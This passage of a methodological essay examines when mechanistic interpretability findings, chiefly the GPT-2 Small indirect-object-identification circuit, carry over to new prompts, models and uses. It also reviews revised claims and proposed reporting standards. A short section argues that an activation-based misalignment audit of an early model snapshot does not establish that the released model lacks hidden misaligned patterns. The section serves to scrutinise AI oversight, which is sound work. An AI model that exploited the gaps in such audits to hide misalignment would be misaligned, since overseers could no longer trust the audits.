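One of Wang and colleagues' experiments makes the explanation easy to test. The S-Inhibition Heads tell the Name Mover Heads which name to avoid in two ways, by the name itself ("John") and by the position where it first occurred. The researchers patched in these heads' outputs from prompts that kept or inverted each signal, or that used an unrelated name, and measured the logit difference:

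| | Position kept | Position inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Name kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Name inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two signals roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31P + 0.99N

P is 1 if the position is kept and −1 if it is inverted. N is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the inverted name. With the position inverted and the name kept, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. A second team can repeat these six measurements on its own prompts. If inverting the position no longer makes the model prefer the wrong name, this explanation of the S-Inhibition Heads doesn't hold on those prompts, whatever the faithfulness score is.

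A number can also change its meaning when it is copied without the rest of the table. *Case Study*, an online audit that grades the IOI claim against a long list of criteria, correctly states at one point that the circuit recovers 87% of the logit difference when everything else is ablated, but elsewhere it gives 87% as the drop from ablating the circuit. Because of the backup mechanisms, neither figure can be calculated from the other. The audit is more useful for the gaps it lists, including the missing confidence interval and the lack of tests on other tasks.

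### Why a list of conditions cannot settle the question

A second team will almost always work under conditions that differ from those in the statement, so it needs to know which differences matter. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) studied this problem for experiments on people. They call an effect transportable if researchers who measured it by experiment in one population can work out its size in another that they can only observe.

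In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and the researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, they can take the Los Angeles effects and weight them by the ages in New York:

effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

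The same calculation works for prompts. Suppose ablating some head lowers the logit difference by 1 on ABBA prompts and by 2 on BABA prompts. A test set with equal numbers of each gives an average of 1.5. If a second team's prompts are 80% ABBA, it should expect an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The team can calculate this without a new experiment, provided name order is the only relevant difference between the two prompt sets and the effect within each order stays the same.

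The second example replaces age with language skill. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it varies with age, which does. If the two cities differ in skill only because New Yorkers learn languages earlier, and the age distributions match, the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. If the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, the researchers have to adjust for it. Nobody recorded age, so the data look the same in both cases, and the researchers can't tell which answer is right without knowing why skill differs.

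Sentence length could mislead an interpretability team in this way. Suppose all the long sentences in the first study were BABA and all the short ones ABBA. The effect would then be 2 on long sentences and 1 on short ones, although length did not cause the difference. A second team with only ABBA prompts, half of them long, would predict an effect of 1.5 if it adjusted for length, but the true effect would be 1.

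In a third example, the treatment changes something that in turn affects the disease, such as a chemical marker in the blood. Backup heads in the IOI circuit are similar, because they change their behaviour when the Name Mover Heads are ablated. Their activity in an intact model doesn't show how they respond to the ablation, so a team can't predict the ablation's effect in a new model from ordinary runs alone.

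Pearl and Bareinboim therefore ask researchers to draw a diagram of what causes what and to mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. Leaving a mechanism unmarked assumes that it works the same way in both. Researchers can then use the diagram to derive whether the old result applies directly, applies after reweighting, or doesn't determine the result in the new setting. A list of conditions can show that sentence length differs between the settings, but not whether length affects the mechanism.

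They also explain why such assumptions rarely appear in print. Researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private", because a list of threats looks prudent while an explicit assumption invites criticism. Many limitations sections in interpretability papers list threats such as "our results may not generalise to other prompts" rather than assumptions that another team can use and test, such as "the effect depends on name order but not on the choice of names".

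Interpretability researchers who have a model's weights can repeat the intervention in the new setting, often within hours, which is an advantage over people who run clinical trials. Transportability then mainly helps them decide which parts of the experiment to repeat. If the weights are not public, outside researchers can usually only observe the model's outputs, so they have to judge whether the result holds in the new setting without repeating the intervention.

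### Three uses, field by field

A second team can start by marking each field of the statement as the same, different or unknown for its own use. It then looks for evidence about every field not marked the same. The team can accept the finding if the evidence shows that the differences don't affect the finding's claim, and should reject it for this use if they do. If there isn't enough evidence to tell, the team has to retest.

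The table applies this to three uses. The first team wants to score circuits found by the ACDC algorithm against the published circuit. The second wants to explain how GPT-2 Small handles sentences with three names. The third wants to explain how Pythia-1.4B, a model from a different family, does the ordinary task.

| Field | Answer key for ACDC | Three names | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Same | Same | Different |
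| Behaviour | Same | Different: two names to rule out | Unknown until measured |
| Inputs | Same | Different: new templates | Same |
| Components | Different: also MLP layers and single connections | Unknown: a second repeated name adds a position | Different: other heads |
| Replacement value | Different: resampling | Different: new reference prompts | Same |
| Metric | Different: KL divergence | Different: two wrong answers | Same |

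### An answer key for a method that uses resampling

ACDC and the published faithfulness test share only two of the six choices that Miller and colleagues distinguish in an ablation. Both start from a clean run and overwrite what lies outside the circuit. They differ in the size of the parts, whether they ablate connections or whole outputs, the token positions, and the replacement value. Changing the replacement value alone can determine whether a connection belongs in the answer key, which is evidence that these differences matter.

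Wang and colleagues found the eight Backup Name Mover Heads by ablating the Name Mover Heads and looking for heads that took over. A method that leaves the Name Mover Heads in place may not select the backup heads. It would then miss 8 of the 26 heads, or 31% of the answer key, even if it described the intact model correctly. The size of the backup group is also partly arbitrary, because the researchers kept the heads whose effect exceeded 2%. They report that the exact choice hardly changes how the circuit behaves, but it does change the score of any method compared with the circuit.

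The team should therefore not use the published circuit as the standard for judging ACDC's results. The smallest adequate retest is to rescore the circuit's 110 connections under ACDC's conditions. The team resamples one connection at a time, at all token positions, and keeps those that change the KL divergence by more than ACDC's threshold. It should list connections to and from the backup heads separately.

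The new key would still miss connections that can substitute for each other, because the retest checks connections one at a time. The retest also doesn't cover connections that the published circuit left out, so the team can use the key to count what ACDC missed but shouldn't count ACDC's additional connections as mistakes. If the team only wants to know whether its code works, a tiny compiled transformer with a known program is a better test.

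An AI agent that searches for circuits needs to be checked against a different answer key, because the paper may be in its training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked GPT-5 about the IOI circuit, it correctly named heads 9.6 and 9.9 as Name Mover Heads. But it called heads 0.1 and 0.10 Previous Token Heads, although the paper lists them as Duplicate Token Heads, and it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. So if an agent reports the wrong role for a head, the error could come from faulty recall instead of a bad experiment.

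### Prompts with three names

Rai and colleagues tested sentences in which three people (Mary, John and Sam) go to a store, and John and Mary then give somebody a drink. The right answer is "Sam". The published algorithm should work here, because discarding the two repeated names leaves only Sam. But GPT-2 Small got 60.8% of 500 such prompts right, compared with about 99% of ordinary prompts. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.2% and 100%. So GPT-2 Small either doesn't fully follow the algorithm or carries it out badly when there are two names to discard.

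They also tested whether circuits carry over between prompts with two names and prompts with three. They used circuits found by automated methods, each with 5% of the model's connections, rather than the 26 published heads. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The first row used a slower method that measures the effect of patching each connection directly, and the last three used EAP-IG.

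| Model | Two-name circuit on three names | Three-name circuit on three names | Three-name circuit on two names | Two-name circuit on two names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, direct patching | 0.77 | 1.06 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

In every row, the circuit found on two-name prompts does clearly worse on three-name prompts than the circuit found on three-name prompts. The three-name circuit does as well, or nearly as well, on two-name prompts as the two-name circuit. The model may use everything on the harder three-name prompts that it uses on the easier ones, plus something more. If so, that is a reason to look for circuits on the harder prompts first.

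The second row is weak evidence, because in GPT-2 Small a circuit found only on two-name BABA prompts scored 0.68 on three names, while the circuit found on three-name prompts scored 0.56. The discovery method can evidently miss useful connections even on the prompts it is run on. The connections changed little between prompt types. In GPT-2 Small, circuits for two names, three names and sentences with an added clause shared between 52% and 57% of their connections, close to the 58% that circuits from two halves of the same dataset typically share.

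None of this shows how the 26 published heads would do, so the verdict is to retest. The test has to differ from the original in three ways:

- The heads that detect repetition must stay active at both repeated names. Otherwise the ablation hides one of the repetitions, which is how the circuit came to outscore the model when the recipient's name was repeated.
- The replacement means must come from three-name templates in which the two givers are replaced by new names.
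- The metric should compare the right name with whichever wrong name has the higher logit.

The team can then run the circuit and the full model on the same prompts and count how often they choose the same name, separating the prompts the model gets right from those it gets wrong. About 740 prompts in each group are enough for a margin of five percentage points. The team should also run ordinary two-name prompts through the same code. If the circuit does badly on those too, the code or the settings are the more likely cause.

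### Another model

The third team first has to check whether its model does the task, and the answer can depend on the prompts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small doesn't solve IOI, because it prefers the right name in only 57% of cases. Wang and colleagues found 99.3%, and Rai and colleagues found 98.8% on ABBA prompts and 99.6% on BABA prompts. The gap is too large to be chance, so the prompts or the scoring must have differed. A team that relied on the 57% figure alone would conclude that GPT-2 Small lacks the ability the IOI circuit is supposed to explain.

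The list of heads can't carry over to Pythia-1.4B, because head 9.9 in one model has no special relation to head 9.9 in another that started from different random weights. The heads' roles might carry over, and Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied the Pythia models, whose developers published 154 snapshots from different points in training, and used 70 prompts from Wang and colleagues' generator.

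They first worked out the IOI circuit in the finished Pythia-160M by the original method. It had the same three main steps as in GPT-2 Small, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one. They then measured how much each step contributed in other snapshots and in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters:

share = (effect of ablating the heads in this step) / (effect of ablating everything that could play their part)

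For example, if cutting off the S-Inhibition Heads from the Name Mover Heads lowers the logit difference by 1.5, and cutting off all earlier heads lowers it by 2, the S-Inhibition Heads' share of the drop is 75%. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. They stayed stable during training once the circuit had formed.

The individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a Name Mover Head after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Other heads took over, and the model's performance didn't fall. A list of heads from one snapshot would have been wrong for a later one, even though the same description of the steps would have fit both.

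The roles of the heads also differed. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no Duplicate Token Heads, although the larger models' circuits do. Negative Name Mover Heads work against the right answer in GPT-2 Small, but heads of this type help in Pythia because they mostly suppress the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits (a correlation of 0.72 for IOI), so the number of heads doesn't generalize across models either.

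This is good evidence that the main steps persist, but it has limits. A share of 50% means that other mechanisms could contribute as much as the one measured. All the models belong to one family and were trained on similar amounts of the same data, and the researchers expect that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions. They didn't study fine-tuning, so the results don't cover models fine-tuned to act as assistants.

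For Pythia-1.4B, the team can accept the claim about roles, which is that heads that copy the right name, directed by S-Inhibition Heads, account for much of the model's preference on ordinary IOI prompts. It should reject the list of heads and the claim that some of them make the correct answer less likely. Tigges and colleagues tested models of this size directly, and their results support accepting the claim about roles. Wang and colleagues' results alone would not have been enough, and their brief look at GPT-2 Medium had already suggested more complicated behaviour.

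### Evidence from other model families

Newer work has found a different mechanism in models from several developers. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) studied how Qwen2.5 models learn a pattern from the prompt when the right continuation depends on a hidden context. The researchers found heads from which they could decode that context, and ablated those with a decoding accuracy above 85%. This made both the model and its induction heads less accurate. They repeated the experiment on Gemma2-2B, Llama3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B, with random heads as a control each time, and found the same kinds of heads with the same causal role in all three.

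That is stronger evidence of generality than a comparison within one family, because different companies built these models and trained them on different data. The models are all similar in size, though, and the task was artificial.

Other work suggests where to expect differences. Franco and colleagues found that mGPT, a multilingual model, does IOI using some signals that work in every language and others specific to one, so a circuit found on English prompts may be only partly right for another language. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares IOI circuits in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. According to its title, architecture matters more than scale.

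A "head" is also not the same unit in every model. In Pythia-6.9B, each of the 32 heads in a layer has its own keys and values, which determine what the head can attend to and what it copies. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 28 heads in a layer share four sets of keys and values. Overwriting one set changes seven heads at once, so "we ablated one head" can describe different interventions in the two models.

For a model like Qwen2.5-7B, where nobody has tested the three steps, the team should retest. It doesn't have to repeat the whole of the original analysis. A small adequate test would go as follows:

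1. Measure the model's accuracy on the team's own prompts, using only names that are one token long in this model.
2. Patch each head's direct route to the output, and list the heads with the largest effect on the logit difference.
3. Check whether those heads attend to the right name and copy names in general. In GPT-2 Small, each Name Mover Head put the name it read among its five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
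4. Find the heads that direct their attention, and repeat the six measurements with kept and inverted signals.
5. Run steps 2 and 4 on random heads as well.

Step 3 isn't enough without the other steps, because a head can have the expected attention pattern without contributing to the task, a point made in the title of *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*.

### A safety judgement based on an early snapshot

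The same check applies when a result about activations supports a safety judgement. For example, Anthropic concludes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that none of the unspoken patterns it found pointed to significant misalignment. It reports in the card that it used a natural language autoencoder to read activations from an early snapshot.

The model field is therefore "different" for anyone who wants to apply this conclusion to the released model. The words "early snapshot" leave out how much training came afterwards and what it was meant to change, and a reader needs both to judge whether the difference matters. The Pythia results can't replace this information, because they concern a simple grammatical task during the first stage of training, whereas later training often aims to change the very behaviour that safety evaluations test for.

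The smallest adequate retest would run the final snapshot on the same transcripts and compare the autoencoder's descriptions of the two snapshots at the same words. The testers would first have to check that the autoencoder describes the final snapshot's activations accurately, since further training may have changed how the model represents things. Without this retest, the readings support a conclusion only about the early snapshot on the sessions that Anthropic examined.

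## Mechanism claims that were later revised

The IOI statement was written with hindsight, after several teams had found where the claim fails. It is harder to know whether stating the conditions at the time would have warned readers about claims that were later revised, but four well-known cases can be used to check. These cases are well known partly because they were revised, so they can't be used to estimate how often interpretability claims fail. That would require choosing claims before knowing how they turned out and then following them up.

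Later work can narrow a claim by showing that it holds for fewer models, inputs or uses than readers assumed. It can also redescribe a claim, when the measurements remain valid but a different account explains them better. A claim counts as withdrawn here when later evidence removes its support, even if its authors never retracted it.

### How small networks combine permutations

There are 120 ways to shuffle five items, and doing one shuffle after another always amounts to a third. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine like this, and that can all be undone, a group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to take two shuffles, a and b, and name the combined shuffle ab. They reported that the networks use matrices:

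1. Turn a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply these to get ρ(ab), the matrix for the combined shuffle.
3. For every possible answer c, calculate the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab.

The rule ρ that assigns a matrix to each shuffle is called a representation. The main network used two representations. The "standard" one assigns each shuffle a 4×4 matrix, and the "sign" one assigns it either 1 or −1.

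The evidence looked strong. The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's logits, and the input weights contained almost nothing else. When the researchers removed the part of the hidden layer that matched the standard ρ(ab), the loss rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.8 expected from random guessing. They found similar patterns in seven groups and two architectures, and concluded that all their networks used this algorithm.

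Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different mechanism. They report that neurons test whether the combined shuffle belongs to a particular coset, such as all the shuffles that move the item in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that item to place k, and the second moves the item in place m to place 1. The item that started in place 5 ends up in place 1 only if k = m. In one example, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 for k = 1 to 5, and 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 for m = 1 to 5. These inputs cancel only when k = m, so a nonzero total rules out the coset. This neuron outputs zero for negative totals, so another neuron has to cover those. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any shuffle.

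In 228 networks, the vast majority of neurons responded almost identically to all the permutations in a coset. Stander and colleagues found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where matrix multiplication is just multiplying two numbers. They argued that most of the earlier evidence for matrix multiplication fitted their account equally well.

For the standard representation, the trace that determines the logits in step 3 equals the number of items that ab and c move to the same place, minus 1. It is 4 for the right answer and at most 2 for a wrong one, because two different shuffles of five items can agree on at most three. A network that multiplies matrices would therefore rank the answers in the same order as one that counts agreements.

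*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but not explained how the neurons work together. The standard matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each item. Each neuron uses a pair of these vectors, and together the neurons cover all 25 pairs. A neuron's weights come from one representation because they are built from that representation's matrices. The weights are constant on cosets because all the shuffles that send a given vector to the same place give the same value.

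This also explained why networks in the original results learned the standard representation much more often than another one with 4×4 matrices. The smallest set of vectors for the other representation has ten members, so a complete circuit for it needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues checked their explanation by turning it into a program that computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a given network, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It guaranteed 0% for about half, and many of these departed from the explanation in specific ways. A similar program based on cosets gave 0% for every network, but this is weak evidence against the coset account because the program had to assume the worst case for everything the account does not specify.

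They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to confirm the coset account, this time on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group has no cosets that a network could use in this way. Every intervention still changed the results in the same direction as in the original experiment. Swapping the weights for the two inputs reduced accuracy to 4%, compared with 1% in the original, and replacing the neurons' activation function with an absolute value lowered the loss in both experiments. The original interventions would therefore probably have given these results whether or not the networks used cosets.

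He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that training almost surely drives each neuron towards a single representation (or a conjugate pair), with coefficients that form a rank-one matrix. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes a rank-one structure of this kind as essentially equivalent to the main claim of Wu, Jaburi and colleagues. The proof covers networks that train on every pair of inputs and whose neurons square their input. The original networks used a different activation function, so the proof doesn't settle how their neurons work together.

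The matrix and coset accounts were both later revised, and a validity statement would have given little warning. Lan and colleagues blame the dispute on inconsistent methods, but Stander and colleagues describe their setup as identical to the original, as do Wu, Jaburi and colleagues. Validity statements listing the model, inputs and task would therefore have matched, even though the teams disagreed about what the same kind of network was doing.

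The entry for what nobody had tested could have helped a little. Chughtai and colleagues showed explicitly how neurons multiply, but only for one-dimensional representations. If the entry had included this limit, readers would have known that the central step, multiplying 4×4 matrices, was still unexplained.

### Where GPT models store facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used denoising, which they called causal tracing, to look for facts in GPT-2 XL (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*). They added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", restored one clean activation at a time, and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered.

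Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the model's state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The researchers proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. To test this, they edited one of these layers with their method, ROME. The edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a standard benchmark, and they took the success of such edits as support for their hypothesis.

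If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the same place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, one fact at a time, using 652 facts known to a larger model, GPT-J. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved. An edit that raises the probability from 2% to 90% scores 0.88 / 0.98 = 0.90.

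At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages make the result look clearer than it is. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from that one layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. The other experiments are more convincing. Hase and colleagues used four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Layer choice explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 points. It helped most on an artificial task designed to resemble tracing, where the edit had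 to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject.

Writing out the two target quantities shows why they can come apart:

| | Causal tracing | Editing with ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Prompt with noise added to the subject | Ordinary prompt |
| Intervention | Restore an activation | Change a layer's weights |
| Score | Probability of the true answer | Probability of a new, false answer |

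Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing can still reveal where a model carries factual information, even if it doesn't show where to intervene. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, which was a reason not to expect one best layer for each fact.

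The claim about middle layers was therefore narrowed to one about an average over facts. Tracing places many individual facts in GPT-J outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit. Zhang and Nanda's comparison narrowed the claim further, since the peak depended largely on the use of noise. The idea that tracing shows which layer to edit was withdrawn, which removed much of the reason to treat a successful edit as evidence of where the fact had been. An edit can also work through a dormant pathway. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which studies a model that isn't a transformer, cites the finding about tracing and editing as a further reason to try edits across many layers.

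Meng and colleagues compared tracing and editing across layers, but they averaged both over all the facts. Readers would have found a warning about this in a validity statement. The averaging entry would have recorded the averaging, and the untested entry would have included whether the layer with the strongest tracing effect for one fact is also the best place to edit that fact.

### From negative name movers to copy suppression

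It was unclear why GPT-2 Small has Negative Name Mover Heads (10.7 and 11.10), which make it worse at IOI. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found an answer by studying head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data.

After the phrase "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On IOI prompts, the Name Mover Heads predict "Mary", a name already in the sentence, so head 10.7 lowers the logit for "Mary" too. In ordinary text, repeating an earlier word is often a mistake, and the head improves the model's predictions overall.

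The head's weights support this account. When it attends to a word, that word is among the ten it suppresses most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues also built an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. They compared it with mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output:

share explained = 1 − (KL when only copy suppression remains) / (KL under mean ablation)

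If mean ablation gave an average KL of 0.010 and the new ablation gave 0.0023, copy suppression would explain 77% of the head's effect. The measured figure was 76.9%.

The 76.9% figure applies only to head 10.7, and it depends on how strict the ablation is. The ablation keeps the head's attention to the 5% of earlier words that the model most strongly predicts, and a stricter version preserved less of the effect. The researchers also did not explain when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

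The new account also changes the explanation of why ablating the Name Mover Heads does so little damage. Suppose a negative head lowers the logit difference by 2 in the intact model. Once the Name Mover Heads are gone, the head has less copying to suppress and might lower it by only 0.5. That makes up for 1.5 of the loss, although the head never favours the right name. The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of this kind of compensation on IOI. The backup heads compensate by starting to copy the name themselves.

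Wang and colleagues' measurements on IOI prompts still hold, but the name "Negative Name Mover" describes a special case of what the heads do. From a validity statement, readers would have learned that the label came from 15 templates about people and objects and that nobody had checked the heads' role on natural text, but not what the heads do there. In this case, testing outside the stated conditions led to a broader claim, which covers nearly any repeated word instead of only names.

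### Sparse autoencoder features as basic units

Many sparse autoencoder features seem to represent a recognisable concept. Some researchers hoped that an autoencoder's list of features would be canonical, meaning unique, complete, and made up of features that could not be divided further. Lin and Liu find an unstated assumption of this kind in two influential papers, by Bricken and colleagues (2023) and Templeton and colleagues (2024). The second paper applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet.

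In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one to see which added something new. According to Lin and Liu, about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one, so the smaller one's list of features was incomplete.

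Researchers also trained autoencoders on the features of another autoencoder. They found that a larger autoencoder's features were often combinations of features from a smaller one. For example, a feature for Paris might split into "city" and "France". A larger autoencoder therefore captures things that a smaller one misses, but its features are not indivisible units.

The claim that sparse autoencoder features are canonical units was withdrawn. If removing a feature changes a model's answers, the effect is real even if another autoencoder would have divided the activation differently. Researchers can report what the feature does in that autoencoder, but can't call it the unit the model uses. Lin and Liu go further and argue that without a canonical set, researchers can't justify attributing behaviour to individual features, which seems too strong. Leask and colleagues think sparse autoencoders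 may still be useful, and suggest choosing a size that suits the task.

A validity statement would have helped if it had given the autoencoder's size and said that nobody had tried another size. Lin and Liu name four assumptions that such work should disclose: the autoencoder recovers the model's true features, each feature is indivisible, each feature stands for one concept, and no important features are missing. Training a second autoencoder of a different size tests at least two of these assumptions.

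### Where stated conditions would have helped

| Claim | Revision | Would a validity statement have warned readers? |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices | Redescribed | Slightly, by marking the multiplication step as unexplained |
| Small networks combine permutations by testing cosets | Redescribed | No |
| Middle MLP layers recall facts at the end of the subject | Narrowed | Yes, through the averaging and the use of noise |
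| Causal tracing shows which layer to edit | Withdrawn | Yes, through the two target quantities |
| Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are negative name movers | Redescribed | Yes about the scope, no about the better explanation |
| Autoencoder features are canonical units | Withdrawn | Yes, through the autoencoder's size |

A statement of conditions is most useful when readers are likely to apply a result to an untested setting or use. It helps much less when two explanations fit the same measurements. Researchers then need an experiment whose result depends on which explanation is right, and a statement could include an entry for it. For the coset account, researchers would have used that entry to name the matrix account as the main rival and to ask whether each intervention would give a different result if the networks did not use cosets. The modulo-53 networks provided an easy way to check, and they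 showed that the interventions could not distinguish the two accounts.

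## Reporting standards proposed for interpretability papers

The coset case suggests asking authors to name the main rival to their explanation, but this only works if somebody makes it a rule and checks it. Several proposals from 2026 would set such rules. Lin and Liu want authors to disclose the assumptions behind causal claims. Mechanistic Validity, a website, offers a procedure for auditing and grading claims. Lan and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ACL conference in July, want a public platform where researchers keep reviewing work after publication. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, wants researchers to commit to a prediction before generating the data that tests it.

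### What authors would have to state

Lin and Liu's norm has five parts:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the identification strategy, meaning the argument that leads from the measured effect to the named cause.
3. A numbered section in the main text lists the identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
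4. For each core assumption, the authors run a test that could refute it, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what happens to the conclusion if the assumptions fail.

Lin and Liu apply this five-part standard to the IOI circuit. In the abstract, the researchers would say that activation patching supports a causal claim, and in the numbered section they would list the three assumptions for patching: completeness, exclusivity and a sufficient metric. Readers would learn why the researchers think their experiment identifies a mechanism. But they might not learn which sentences the researchers used, or that the researchers replaced the other heads' outputs with a mean over three-name prompts, because none of the five parts covers these details.

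Mechanistic Validity's *How to Audit a Claim* covers them better. An auditor makes five passes through a paper, in order. For the claim that 26 heads implement IOI in GPT-2 Small, the passes would go roughly as follows:

1. Identify the kind of claim. "Implement" makes this a causal claim about a mechanism.
2. Check that the evidence suits that kind of claim. The researchers ran the circuit with everything else ablated, which this kind of claim requires. Using only one ablation method earns a reservation.
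3. Look for sentences that go beyond the evidence.
4. Check whether the paper deals with standard alternatives, for example that the heads are general-purpose or that the result comes from regularities in the templates.
5. Check that the conclusion gives the model and its size, the task and prompts, the ablation method and where it was applied, the number of prompts, the random seeds and the checkpoint, and what nobody has tested.

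The fifth pass comes close to a full validity statement, but it omits the metric. The format in Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V5 — Scope Honesty* omits it too. Its example describes zero ablation of one MLP layer in GPT-2 Small, on 200 prompts with three seeds, but not how the experimenters scored the output. A team could report the IOI circuit's score as a ratio of means or as a mean of ratios, which differ substantially, without changing the scope statement.

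The third pass comes with lists of permitted verbs, which conflict with other advice. Mechanistic Validity allows "encodes" for claims about what activations represent, but Joshi and colleagues told their annotators to treat the same word as a counterfactual claim. A careful probing paper could therefore pass one check and fail the other.

Lan and colleagues propose voluntary guidelines that stay minimal and open to revision. Their examples include reporting the datasets, interventions, thresholds and code. *FlyHack* (2026) makes a narrower recommendation, based on tests of claims about a model of the fly's visual system whose connections follow the fly's own wiring. The circuits it found depended on how it represented a circuit and on which trained copy of the model it examined. It therefore recommends stating the model family, intervention, circuit representation and trained copy with each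 claim.

| Proposal | Inputs compulsory? | Replacement value compulsory? | Metric compulsory? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | No | No | No, though authors may have to defend it as an assumption | Peer reviewers |
| Mechanistic Validity | Yes | In part: the ablation method, but not the prompts behind a mean | Only in a separate report on baselines | Anyone who audits the claim, including its authors |
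| Lan and colleagues | Suggested | Suggested | Suggested | Other researchers, professional auditors and AI tools |
| *FlyHack* | No | In part: the intervention | No | Not specified |

No proposal in the table makes the inputs, interventions and score all compulsory in one place. But Asiaee's checklist includes all three, and Joshi and colleagues' checklist covers them through the target quantity. Sheng and Fu's recommendations add what is needed to compare two circuits.

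A form with fixed fields also has a drawback, because its fields may not suit explanations that aren't circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses 1990s work that described recurrent networks as finite-state automata, machines that move between a limited number of states as they read a sentence. If those researchers ablated nothing, they would have had nothing to enter in a field for the replacement value. Lin and Liu's norm would still apply, since under it authors state whatever assumptions their method needs.

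### Do papers already disclose their assumptions?

Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. In the first, a single coder searched the main text of ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six partly discussed their assumptions. The coder found no test that could refute the claim in any of the papers, but three offered a partial substitute. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without saying what else would have to be true, and three more did so in part.

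The ten papers were not a random sample, and one coder's judgements are hard to check without rereading the papers. The audit's description of the IOI paper doesn't match the paper itself. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, but the circuit has 26. Lin and Liu record no test that could refute the claim, but Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit was complete and reported that it failed the hardest test. Completeness is the first assumption on Lin and Liu's own list for patching. They also fault the IOI paper for not addressing a concern about parallel pathways that they credit to Makelov and colleagues, whose paper came out a year later. Lin and Liu make another error in saying that Bricken and colleagues' features came from GPT-2, since that work used a one-layer transformer.

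The second audit covered 30 papers and used two coders, who worked independently. Cohen's kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders assigned the same claim type to 80% of the papers. They would have agreed on about 54.5% by chance, so κ = 0.255 / 0.455 = 0.56.

| What the coders judged | Same code | Kappa |
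|---|---|---|
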